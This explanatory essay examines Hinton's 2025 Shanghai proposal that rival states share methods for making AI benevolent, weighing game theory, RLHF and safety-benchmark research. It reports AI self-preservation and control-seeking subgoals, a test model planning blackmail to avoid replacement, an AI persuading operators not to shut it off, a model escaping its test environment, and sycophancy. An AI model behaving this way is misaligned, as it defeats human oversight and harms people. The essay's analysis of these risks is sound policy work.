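# Geoffrey Hinton's 2025 Shanghai proposal that rival states share methods for making AI benevolent

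## What Hinton proposed in Shanghai

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, did much of the early research on neural networks, the technology behind almost all of today's artificial intelligence. On 26 July 2025, in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he proposed that rival countries work together on how to train a highly intelligent system so that it does not want to take control from people. Each country could still keep secret how it makes its systems smarter.

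Hinton was 77 at the time. He had won the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computing, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he timed his 2023 departure from Google so that he could speak freely about the danger that an AI smarter than people "may not need us at all". He fears an AI takeover, in which AI systems hold lasting control instead of people.

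The conference is an annual event with strong backing from the Chinese government. China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) reports that more than 1,200 guests from over 30 countries and regions attended the opening. Premier Li Qiang gave a keynote there and, as Geopolitechs (2025) reported, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. Three days earlier, the White House had announced a plan for American "global dominance" in AI, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*, from the Russian state broadcaster RT. Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025) reports that Hinton was making his first public appearance in China. Shortly before the conference, he and more than 20 other experts had signed a consensus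 statement on AI safety.

### The speech

Hinton had been giving versions of the talk for about two years. It starts from a difference between computers and brains. In an abstract for an earlier version, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) pointed out that digital computers allow exactly the same model to run on physically different machines, "which makes the model immortal". If one machine is destroyed, the stored connection strengths will work on another. A person's knowledge, however, depends on the quirks of one particular brain and dies with it.

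Copies of a model can also pool what they learn, as Hinton explained in an interview with Nicholas Thompson on 9 July 2025 (transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025). Developers make many copies of one network and train each on a different share of the data. Each copy computes a gradient, which is the list of small changes to its connection strengths that would improve its performance on what it has just seen. The copies average their gradients and all make the averaged change, so each benefits from data only the others saw. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which Hinton puts at about 100 bits each. Copies of a model with a trillion connection strengths can share trillions of bits in one round of averaging, at least ten billion times as much as a sentence. This faster sharing is a reason to doubt that such systems will stop at the human level, though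 it does not guarantee better judgement.

Hinton then turned to agents, AI systems that act in the world, for instance by buying things on a user's behalf. Agents need to be able to set their own subgoals. Hinton's usual example is a traveller who wants to reach another continent and must first get to an airport. He argues that staying in existence and gaining more control are subgoals that help with nearly any task, so a capable agent will arrive at both even if nobody gave it either. Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, quote him making this argument to the conference. He had earlier begun to describe the first subgoal to Thompson as a self-preservation instinct, but corrected himself and said the AI would have figured it out.

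Hinton often cites one experiment as evidence, and he described it in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), a podcast released two days before the speech. Researchers let a model read emails showing that an engineer was having an affair, then told the model that this engineer was about to replace it. The model came up with a plan to blackmail him. The researchers had supplied both the threat of replacement and the compromising emails, so the experiment shows that a model can produce such a plan, but not how often one would do so in ordinary use.

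Hinton told the conference that people could not rely on switching off a dangerous system, because it would talk its operators out of doing so. "We will be like three-year-olds and they will be like adults," RT quoted him as saying. On the podcast he attributed the idea of a big off button to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and added that an AI which by then allocates work to data centres may be able to interfere with the button's mechanism. In his view, cutting the system off from every network would not help either, so long as it can still talk to someone.

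### The tiger cub

Hinton compared people developing AI to someone with a tiger cub for a pet. The owner can either train it "so it never wants to kill you", in the words RT reported, or get rid of it. He said that getting rid of AI is no longer an option, which leaves training it. On the podcast, he had explained that nuclear weapons are good only for blowing things up, but AI has so much potential in healthcare, education and industry that nobody will give it up. He had also said that a country couldn't check that the others had stopped without access to all their servers.

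By the time he spoke in Shanghai, Hinton had turned the tiger cub from a reason to worry into an argument by elimination for research on making AI benevolent. In an April 2025 interview with CBS News, which Nolan (2025) covered for Fortune in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, his point was that you should worry unless you know the animal won't turn on you. On 9 July he said the cub "can already blackmail you", and later in the same conversation he called for an international effort to set up research institutes on making AI benevolent. On the podcast he stressed that the grown animal will certainly be able to kill, so everything depends on whether it wants to.

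The tiger cub image works as a warning because a cub's good behaviour is little evidence of how the adult will behave, and the owner has to act before finding out. It misleads in other respects. Developers produce an AI's dispositions through the data and rewards they choose, whereas a keeper has to work around instincts the tiger evolved. Training should therefore be more promising for AI than for tigers, which the image hides. Unlike a predator, the AI in Hinton's argument has no inclination to harm and seeks control only as a means to goals people gave it. An owner who tames one cub has solved the problem, but many companies and several governments are developing AI at once, and one developer's care does not make the others' systems safe. The case for international cooperation rests on this last difference, which the image leaves out.

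### The proposal and its wordings

Hinton thought countries could cooperate on preventing AI from dominating humanity, because none of them wants that to happen. He ruled out cooperation on cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons and fake videos that manipulate public opinion, where states' interests conflict. RT reported that he thought nations could form a "network of institutions" to work on the shared problem, and he compared this to Soviet-American cooperation over nuclear weapons during the Cold War. In an interview at the conference, he told Jin and Qian that each country should do sovereign research on making AI beneficial and share the results with everyone. Pandaily similarly describes a proposal under which states could share methods that make AI safer while withholding those that make it more intelligent.

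Hinton's plan depends on how separate two bodies of knowledge are. The first is benevolence techniques, methods of training an AI so that it does not want to take control from people and cares about their welfare. The second is capability know-how, the architectures, training recipes and data that make an AI more able. Hinton's claim about how the two relate appears in at least three wordings, and the differences between them matter.

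China Daily quoted him in English as saying that the first kind of technique "may be moderately independent" of the second, which hedges the claim with both "may" and "moderately". The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr published an edited and translated transcript in which the techniques are "different from" each other. This much weaker claim would not support the proposal, because techniques can differ and still depend on each other, as calculus differs from algebra but requires it. Speaking to Zhao in December 2025, Hinton called the two "more or less independent". He dropped the "may", but he was now comparing the *issue* of how to stop an AI wanting control with the *issue* of how to make it smarter, rather than comparing techniques. Those issues could be independent even if the methods for addressing them overlap a good deal.

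Translation explains some of the differences in wording. Hinton lectures in English, and 36Kr's version passed through Chinese. Jin and Qian's quotations probably did too, since their tiger sentence has the same content as RT's but in different English. China Daily's sentence reads stiffly, like text from a slide, so it is the most likely record of what Hinton himself wrote for Shanghai. The December interview also seems to be in his own English, since at one point he says he does not know how a term works in Chinese. Hinton himself therefore seems to have moved from "may be moderately" to "more or less", and the Shanghai proposal is best judged by the cautious July version.

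The fullest description of how this would work also came in December. A research institute in each country would get access to that country's smartest AI, which in the leading countries means a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time. The institute would test whether a given technique stops the model from wanting to take over. It would then tell its counterparts abroad which techniques worked "without revealing how their smartest AI works". Similar bodies, called AI safety institutes, already exist, and states usually set them up to test advanced AI and research its risks.

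### What Hinton means by benevolent

Hinton considers an AI benevolent if it could take over but does not want to. He thinks anything smarter than people will inevitably have the power to wipe them out. "It'll have the ability, it mustn't want to," he said on the One Decision podcast. "Want" here means the tendencies that training has left in the system. Developers cannot edit those tendencies like lines of ordinary software, and Hinton compares their influence to a parent's over a child, where the example set matters most. He would stop training models on everything on the web, which includes serial killers' diaries, but he does not think better data would solve the whole problem.

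Most researchers would call this alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. Hinton told Zhao that the term confuses him because people's values conflict. Asking an AI to align with all of them is like asking for a line parallel to two lines at right angles to each other. Benevolence in his original sense is a less demanding goal. Governments that disagree about censorship or war can still agree that no AI should depose them, which makes the aim a candidate for cooperation between rivals.

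Within weeks, Hinton went further and said developers should give AI "maternal instincts", in an August 2025 talk in Las Vegas covered by Fortune (2025). He argued that a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a much less intelligent being controls a much more intelligent one, and that it works because mothers evolved to care. He tied this idea to the Shanghai proposal. News Controller (2025) quotes him calling it the one place for "genuine international collaboration", because no country wants AI to take over. A year later, in a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent, he was still urging developers to make AIs care about people more than about themselves.

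The maternal version is hard to reconcile with the one from Shanghai. Babies may get their way when they cry, but they do not run the household, and Hinton told Zhao that people would have to give up the idea of being the boss. He went further in September 2026, saying that a "very benevolent" superintelligence would push people aside only when its task required it, but that something so much smarter would often take control anyway, because that is how things get done (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). An AI can therefore be benevolent in the maternal sense and still take over. A government might join research into machines that leave it in charge but refuse to join research into machines that would look after it.

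Hinton argued in December 2025 that the instinct would last because an AI able to rewrite its own code would choose to keep its concern for people, just as most mothers would refuse, for the baby's sake, to switch off their maternal feelings. This reasoning is sound for deliberate changes, because an agent judges a proposed change by its current goals. But this tendency gives no protection if a change erodes the concern by accident or if training instilled the concern imperfectly in the first place.

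Hinton seems less sure than he was. At a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he questioned whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would survive in a system able to modify its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). The article paraphrases a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, so the exact strength of his doubt is uncertain. He has not dropped the idea. At the same festival, he told *The Telegraph* that without AIs that really care about us, "we're toast". But he no longer relies on it alone. Constantin (2026) reported that month in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

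### The argument in four premises

Hinton has never set the proposal out as a formal argument. Put in that form, it needs four premises:

1. Every state wants to prevent AI takeover.
2. States share methods where their interests align.
3. Benevolence techniques are largely separable from capability know-how.
4. An institute can pass on its results without revealing the model it tested.

If all four hold, states that compete over everything else in AI can still share what they learn about making it benevolent. The first two explain why they would want to. An AI takeover that started in one country would spread to others, so a state benefits when its rival uses a good technique. Hinton told Jin and Qian that any country that found one would be "very happy to share it".

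The other two premises concern what a state would give away by sharing. Premise 3 fails if the technique itself would help a rival build a smarter AI. Even if it wouldn't, premise 4 fails if the evidence that the technique works reveals how the tested model was built. None of the premises requires a working technique to exist yet, and Hinton does not think one does. "We don't know how to do that," he said on the podcast, two days before he asked the world's governments to work on the problem together.

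## Whether rival states would share such methods

Hinton thinks rival states would share benevolence techniques because, as he told Zhao in December 2025, people cooperate when their interests are aligned and compete when they are "anti-aligned". As in Shanghai, he said states would compete on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and fake videos but cooperate to prevent AI takeover. By December he had added a second shared interest, making it hard to create new viruses with AI.

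States' interests can both conflict and overlap on the same issue. Governments want to keep their own cyberweapons secret, but they all lose if criminals get similar tools. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports a warning by scientists from several countries that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Governments can therefore have reason to cooperate even where their interests mostly conflict. A shared aim does not guarantee cooperation, however. Two governments can both fear an AI takeover and still keep secret what they know about preventing one, because they think the danger is remote, fear each other more, or want different things from an AI that stays under control.

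### Doubts that AI could take over

A government that considers an AI takeover impossible gains nothing from making a rival's AI benevolent. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, came close to that view in September 2026. Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI will destroy humanity within the next few decades. Huang told a New York Times podcast that this figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, Constantin reported. Huang's opinion mattered for diplomacy because he had access to the people who conduct it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he attended that year's May and September meetings between Presidents Trump and Xi.

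Hinton answered in October that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than making a specific prediction. He said that if someone told you a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, you wouldn't get on. The example shows that a 10% risk is worth acting on, but Huang's complaint was that nobody has grounds for the 10%. A better reply is that sharing methods can make sense even if the risk is far below 10%.

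Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that a rival's AI will take over, and that sharing a technique would cut that probability by a fraction r. If the government would lose L in a takeover and give up C in competitive advantage by sharing, then sharing is worthwhile whenever p × r × L is greater than C. L includes the government's own survival, so sharing can be worthwhile even if p is small. For a leader who puts p at 0.1% instead of 10%, the limit on C is a hundred times lower, and a leader who puts p at zero has no reason under this argument to share. C can still fall below a very low limit if the technique gives the rival almost no competitive advantage, so much depends on whether it would also help the rival build a smarter AI.

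Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, disagrees with Hinton about the aim as well as the risk. In Shanghai in September 2025, less than two months after Hinton spoke there, he said that the fear of AI was exaggerated and was being stoked by organisations and people who benefit from it. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he presented AI as the inevitable next step in the evolution of the universe, said that power naturally passes to whoever is most intelligent, and urged people to welcome this with "courage, pride and a sense of adventure". Someone with this view would not want to prevent the outcome Hinton fears. Sutton also prefers "decentralized cooperation" to a common purpose. Hinton's network would be fairly decentralised, since each country would do its own research, but it needs a common purpose.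 However, premise 1 is about states, and neither the US nor the Chinese government talks about AI as Sutton does.

China's leaders have come closer to stating Hinton's fear. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told that year's Shanghai conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as translated in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that works on AI risk. *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, from DigiChina, a forum hosted at Stanford, called this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but found it unclear whether he meant what alignment researchers mean by the term. An essay published a day earlier in the party's top theory journal pointed to a wider concern with preserving human judgement and power in the age of AI. The measures Xi listed were laws, monitoring,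 early warning and emergency response. A government can want all of these without believing that an AI might come to want control, and such a government may have little interest in how to train an AI not to want it.

### Fear of losing the race

A government may accept that AI could take over and still be more afraid that a rival will get there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct this reasoning before rejecting it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for a system at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. On the racing view, whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else. Each of two states, A and B, then decides whether to race, with these payoffs:

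| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Only the order of the payoffs matters. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, getting 4 instead of 3 or 2 instead of 0, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, though each would have got 3 if neither had raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

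Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the argument for racing gets the payoffs wrong. Racing states sacrifice some safety for speed, which raises the risk of AI takeover, preventive war and other catastrophes that would harm the winner too. Winning might not bring domination. A state that races also makes its rival more likely to race, so it can't treat the rival's choice as fixed.

Another answer is that Hinton's proposal does not require any state to slow down. The table is about pace, and a state can share a benevolence technique while developing AI as fast as it can. If sharing has no downside, the state should hand over the technique even when it gets nothing in return, because it gains from the rival's AI being safe. The states would then not face a prisoner's dilemma. But the dilemma could return even if the technique contained no capability know-how, because a rival that had been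 holding back out of fear of its own AI might speed up once it had a technique it trusted. A government bent on winning would count that as a downside of sharing, and might prefer that its rival stay afraid.

### Obedient or benevolent

States that agree on preventing takeover may still want different AIs. Hinton objects to the term "alignment" because human values conflict, but that conflict is also a problem for his own proposal. As an example, he told Zhao that some people in the Middle East think bombing an urban area to kill one terrorist is justified, while others consider it a war crime. An army that carries out such a strike wants an AI that will help plan it, and a model that cares about everyone's welfare might refuse. In the same interview, Hinton said that controlling AI makes it very easy for a government to suppress dissent, and that this was true of both the US and China. A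 government that uses AI this way would see the AI's concern for dissidents as a defect.

An AI that seizes control obeys nobody, so a government that wants an obedient AI needs a way to train out the wish for control just as much as a government that wants a kind one. A democracy and a dictatorship could both use that technique, but they are unlikely to share one for making AI care about people in general. The case for sharing therefore holds only if researchers can train an AI not to seek control without also training it to care about people. Hinton's later idea of maternal instincts makes this harder, because it relies on the AI's care for people to restrain it.

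Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, separately from AI takeover, the risk that a group in control of a fully obedient AGI uses it to dominate the world. A state might reasonably fear a rival's perfectly obedient AI more than an unreliable one, in which case it would not want to help the rival make its AI obedient.

### Responses from scientists

Few people have publicly responded to the sharing proposal. The most direct exchange came on the day of the speech, when Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, questioned Hinton on stage. In the transcript published by Geopolitechs, Zhou called the proposal a great idea but wasn't sure how far it could go. He asked whether any one method could make models of different intelligence levels benevolent, and noted that Newton's laws work for slow objects but fail near the speed of light. Hinton said he hoped for a universal method but it might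 not be achievable, and he agreed that the techniques would probably have to evolve as systems got smarter.

Zhou's technical point also affects the motive to share. If techniques stop working as models improve, the country with the most advanced models learns little from one a generation behind, while the country behind gets the leader's methods before it needs them. The leader's only reason to share would then be its interest in other countries' safety. But it would lose little by sharing techniques for models it no longer uses.

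The nearest thing to collective support for Hinton's plan is a consensus statement he signed shortly before the conference, although it preceded his speech by a day. It came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and foreign scientists. According to a summary by Geopolitechs, the statement called on developers to test models thoroughly before deployment, and to disclose the risks to governments once a model reaches dangerous capabilities. It called on countries to agree on verifiable red lines, and on scientists and developers to invest in AI that is safe by design. To manage the red lines, it proposed a coordinating body that would bring national AI safety agencies together, much like Hinton's network. These agencies would exchange information about risks and standardise their tests, but the statement did not call on countries to share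 methods for designing safer AI.

### What China and the United States have discussed

On the day Hinton spoke, China released a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan alongside its proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan's points include sharing information about threats, mutual recognition of safety-testing platforms and, in a passage on open-source software, the open flow of "non-sensitive technical resources". The plan does not mention techniques for making AI benevolent, though they could fit under that last phrase if governments considered them non-sensitive. Premier Li Qiang's speech focused on access to AI, and he offered to share China's development experience and products, especially with poorer countries.

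The US AI Action Plan, published the same week, has "Winning the Race" in its title. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its statement that it is "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" as an example of the view they reject. China's government has also criticised that view, at least in public. MIRI's memo quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warning the 2025 World Economic Forum about "reckless competition among countries".

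By December 2025 Hinton had given up on early American participation. He told Zhao that Trump was determined to dominate AI completely and was "impossible to collaborate with". He thought Chinese leaders were far more likely to understand the threat because many of them are engineers. He suggested that some European countries, Singapore and South Korea could start, perhaps with China as a very important partner, and that the United States could join later.

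American companies build many of the most capable models, and the founding institutes of such a group would have no access to them. If Zhou is right about techniques and intelligence levels, results from other models might not carry over. The group could still give its results to American developers for free, and its members would have good reason to want those developers to use them.

The United States did start talking to China about AI under Trump, but not about sharing methods for making it benevolent. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI, which looked likely to end a two-year freeze, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the summit had produced no joint statement on AI, specific project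 or new rules.

In September, at a summit in Washington, the United States and China set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. Both governments said the dialogue's purpose was to "exchange views on risks and benefits", in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

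US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most detailed agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". Neither government has announced any plan to share alignment methods. Sharing testing practices comes closest, but developers would not learn how to train a model not to seek control from a test that might reveal that it would.

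When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the US government also moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

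These talks fit Hinton's rule badly. The most specific commitment concerns military AI, a subject on which he says states' interests conflict. The public agenda doesn't include methods for training AI not to take over, on which he expects states to agree. One likely reason is that the military pledge was easy to make. In Bessent's account, it includes no way to check whether either side keeps it, and it addresses a danger that military leaders can easily imagine.

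Distrust is probably another reason. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel recalls from experience as an American diplomat that earlier efforts turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues. Kimmel adds that Chinese state media have accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials have recommended the talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government that expects the other side to use a safety exchange to gather intelligence will be careful about what it shares.

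### The scientists' letter of October 2026

Unlike the Shanghai network, the global body that Hinton and about 400 other scientists called for in a letter on 13 October 2026 would standardise how developers contain AI models and keep a record of containment failures. Developers would have to report every security incident involving such a failure, and the reports would eventually become public, according to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. The letter followed an incident that summer in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

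Members of the Shanghai network would work on shaping an AI's goals and tell each other which training techniques had succeeded. The body described in the letter would work on keeping an AI confined whatever its goals, and would learn from failures. Hinton had argued in Shanghai that people could not contain a system much smarter than themselves, because it would persuade them to let it out. Containment can still be worth improving for today's models, and it might give researchers more time to work on benevolence.

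Incident reporting also avoids some of the objections to sharing techniques. A government can want to know that a foreign model has broken into computer systems without believing in AI takeover, and the September agreement between the United States and China already provides for such a channel, though only between those two countries. But a public register with common standards requires more of governments than Hinton's network would. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has gone further and suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing and release of models as well as receive incident reports. Given Trump's stance in Shenzhen, the United States is unlikely to join such a board soon. The Shanghai network would be easier for it to accept, since members would keep control of their own research and would not have to follow common rules.

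## Whether making AI benevolent can be separated from making it smarter

A government that wants a rival's AI to be safe will still hesitate to share a technique that makes the rival stronger. The rival might learn from it how to build a smarter model, or might start using a powerful model it had held back as too dangerous. Benevolence techniques may also not be a separate body of knowledge. If models become safer as they become more capable, the only knowledge worth sharing is how to make them more capable.

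Separability is the degree to which a state can learn and use benevolence techniques without also making its AI more capable. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) call it a capability externality when safety work improves a model's performance as a side effect, and their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

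### What a rival would learn from RLHF

RLHF is the hard case for Hinton because developers adopted it to make models do what people want, and it made the models far more useful. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a model that had only learned to predict the next word of a text, into one called InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

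1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The scores are set so that a contractor prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of 2 means 88%.
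3. InstructGPT answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted InstructGPT to earn higher scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model that came out of step 1.

Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion connection strengths to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. Step 3 took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF improved helpfulness more than making a model 100 times larger did.

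In another sense InstructGPT was no smarter. At first it did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, which researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in more of the original next-word training. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain that models learn most of their capabilities in pretraining, the first and largest training stage, and that alignment training then draws them out. But a company or an army cares about what it can get a model to do. In 2022, a state that had GPT-3 but not RLHF would have gained a great deal from reading those three steps, so RLHF was then a poor candidate for sharing with a rival.

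Sharing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would give away much less today, because OpenAI published the method and developers everywhere use it. If a rival's developers already use RLHF, another state could send them pairs of answers, one showing an AI seizing control and the other showing it declining to, without teaching them anything about raising performance. Sharing an improvement to RLHF itself, such as a reward model that is harder to fool, would give away more, because it would also help to train an AI that programs better.

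RLHF does not by itself make a model benevolent, because its effect depends on what the contractors reward. InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did when users asked for it.

### Data, written principles and interpretability

Hinton's suggestion of choosing training data more carefully covers its order as well as its content. He told Zhao that he would let a child read serial killers' diaries only once the child had a strong moral sense. A state could share a rule for excluding documents without revealing anything about the rest of its data, and a rival could apply the rule to its own collection. Ouyang and colleagues mention earlier researchers who wrote a list of trigger phrases and removed every document that made a language model likely to produce one. A model trained on the remaining documents generated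 less harmful text but was slightly worse at predicting language. However, knowing which data to use, and in what order, is also valuable for making models more capable. If benevolence depended on the whole curriculum, a state could not share the technique without sharing that knowledge too.

Written principles are easier to share. In constitutional AI, developers write down how the model should behave, and a language model uses this document to do the grading that contractors do in RLHF. A rival who read the document would learn the developers' values but nothing about how to make a model smarter. The grading method is more sensitive because AI feedback can cover more data and harder tasks than contractors can. Dung and Mai list improved performance among the attractions of AI feedback. A state could keep its grading method secret and publish only the principles, provided the rival had its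 own way to train a model on them.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. In one branch, called representation engineering, researchers show a model contrasting examples, such as honesty and dishonesty, and look for a pattern in its internal activity that distinguishes the two. They then strengthen or weaken that pattern to change how the model behaves. Dung and Mai point out that developers can do this to a finished model with few resources, and they know of no evidence that it reduces performance much. A rival would learn little about training a smarter model from a description of the procedure. The pattern is a list of numbers that fits only the model it came from, though the list's length reveals the width of one of the network's layers. More ambitious interpretability research could reveal more, since people who understand how a model solves problems may see how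 to improve it.

### Whether safety comes with capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether common safety tests measure anything other than capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, such as mathematics and medical exam questions, and put every test on the same scale. They calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. This sum captured about 71% of the variation in the scores, and they used it as each model's capability score.

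For each safety test, they then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares how two measures rank the models. 100% means the order is the same, and −100% means it is reversed. They counted anything below 40% as low. In the results below, a positive figure means more capable models scored as safer.

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
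| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation, as graded by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues warn against "safetywashing", in which developers present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, for example, were standard tests of alignment with human preferences, but people prefer answers from smarter models. More capable models did worse on the tests closest to Hinton's concern. They flattered users more and tended to seek more power in the MACHIAVELLI games, although scores in those games differed little between models. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability while tests of behaviour may not, but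 they advise measuring each test instead of relying on this distinction. Hinton wants to change what an AI is inclined to do, and these results give no reason to expect that greater capability will do that.

Even the high correlations do not prove that the techniques are inseparable, because they compare different models. A state deciding whether to share a technique needs to know what happens when a developer applies it to one model. Large companies may spend heavily on both capability and safety, which would make the two rise together even if the methods had nothing in common. Human preference and capability rise together across models, but when OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, preference rose sharply while several test scores fell.

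*Safetywashing* raises a stronger concern about what researchers count as safety work. Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI at tasks too hard for people to check. Ren and colleagues found that two datasets common in this field had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% with capability, and they argue that many of the field's methods are capability research under another name. Members of Hinton's network would need such methods to train a model smarter than themselves, but they could not assume the methods were safe to share just because a safety team had developed them.

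Later research has weakened the idea that capability determines safety in either direction. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, measuring capability with two knowledge tests. More capable models tended to do better at simulated retail tasks (a correlation of 60%) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios like the one Hinton cites (−44%). When the researchers added 19 models, the second correlation shrank to −16%, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the relationship had really changed.

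The differences between developers matter more for Hinton's proposal. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in the models' rankings on the blackmail scenarios. This would make sense if some developers had better safety techniques that did not depend on a smarter model. The researchers treat the result as exploratory because the study included few models from each developer and the knowledge tests may have missed other abilities.

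Institutes would also have to decide what counts as success. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 tests and found that models rank similarly on different tests of the same capability, but often not on tests that share a safety label such as refusal or bias. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found a similar pattern in the data from *Safetywashing*, where the safety tests least related to capability were largely unrelated to one another, except for three that all measured resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). A technique can therefore raise one safety score without reducing a model's tendency to seek control.

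### Making a rival's model safe enough to use

A method for making AI benevolent can strengthen a rival even if it reveals nothing about how to make AI smarter. Consider a hypothetical state that will deploy a model only if the chance of a serious failure is below 2%. Its best model has a 10% chance, so the state doesn't deploy it. Another state then shares a method that cuts the chance to 1%. The first state now deploys the model in its industry and army, even though the model is no smarter than before.

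An unsafe model endangers everyone, so sharing the method can also benefit the state that shares it, depending on what the rival would have done without it. If the rival would have kept to its 2% rule, it would not have deployed the model, and sharing raises the chance of a failure in deployment from zero to 1%. A model in a laboratory is not perfectly safe either, as the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment showed. If the rival would have given in to competitive pressure and deployed the model anyway, sharing cuts the chance of a failure from 10% to 1%.

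Let q be the probability that the rival would have deployed the unsafe model. Without the method, the chance of failure is 10% × q. With it, the chance is 1%, so sharing reduces the danger only if q is above 10%. The sharing state also has to consider competition. If a failure would cost it L, and the rival's use of a model it would otherwise have held back would cost it D, sharing is worthwhile when

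(0.10q − 0.01) × L > (1 − q) × D.

L has to be more than 12.5 times D at q = 50%, but only more than 1.25 times D at q = 90%. The case for sharing is therefore stronger the more reckless the rival is, which is awkward for a network based on trust. But a government that believes there is an AI race will tend to assume its rival is reckless, so by this reasoning it should be more willing to share.

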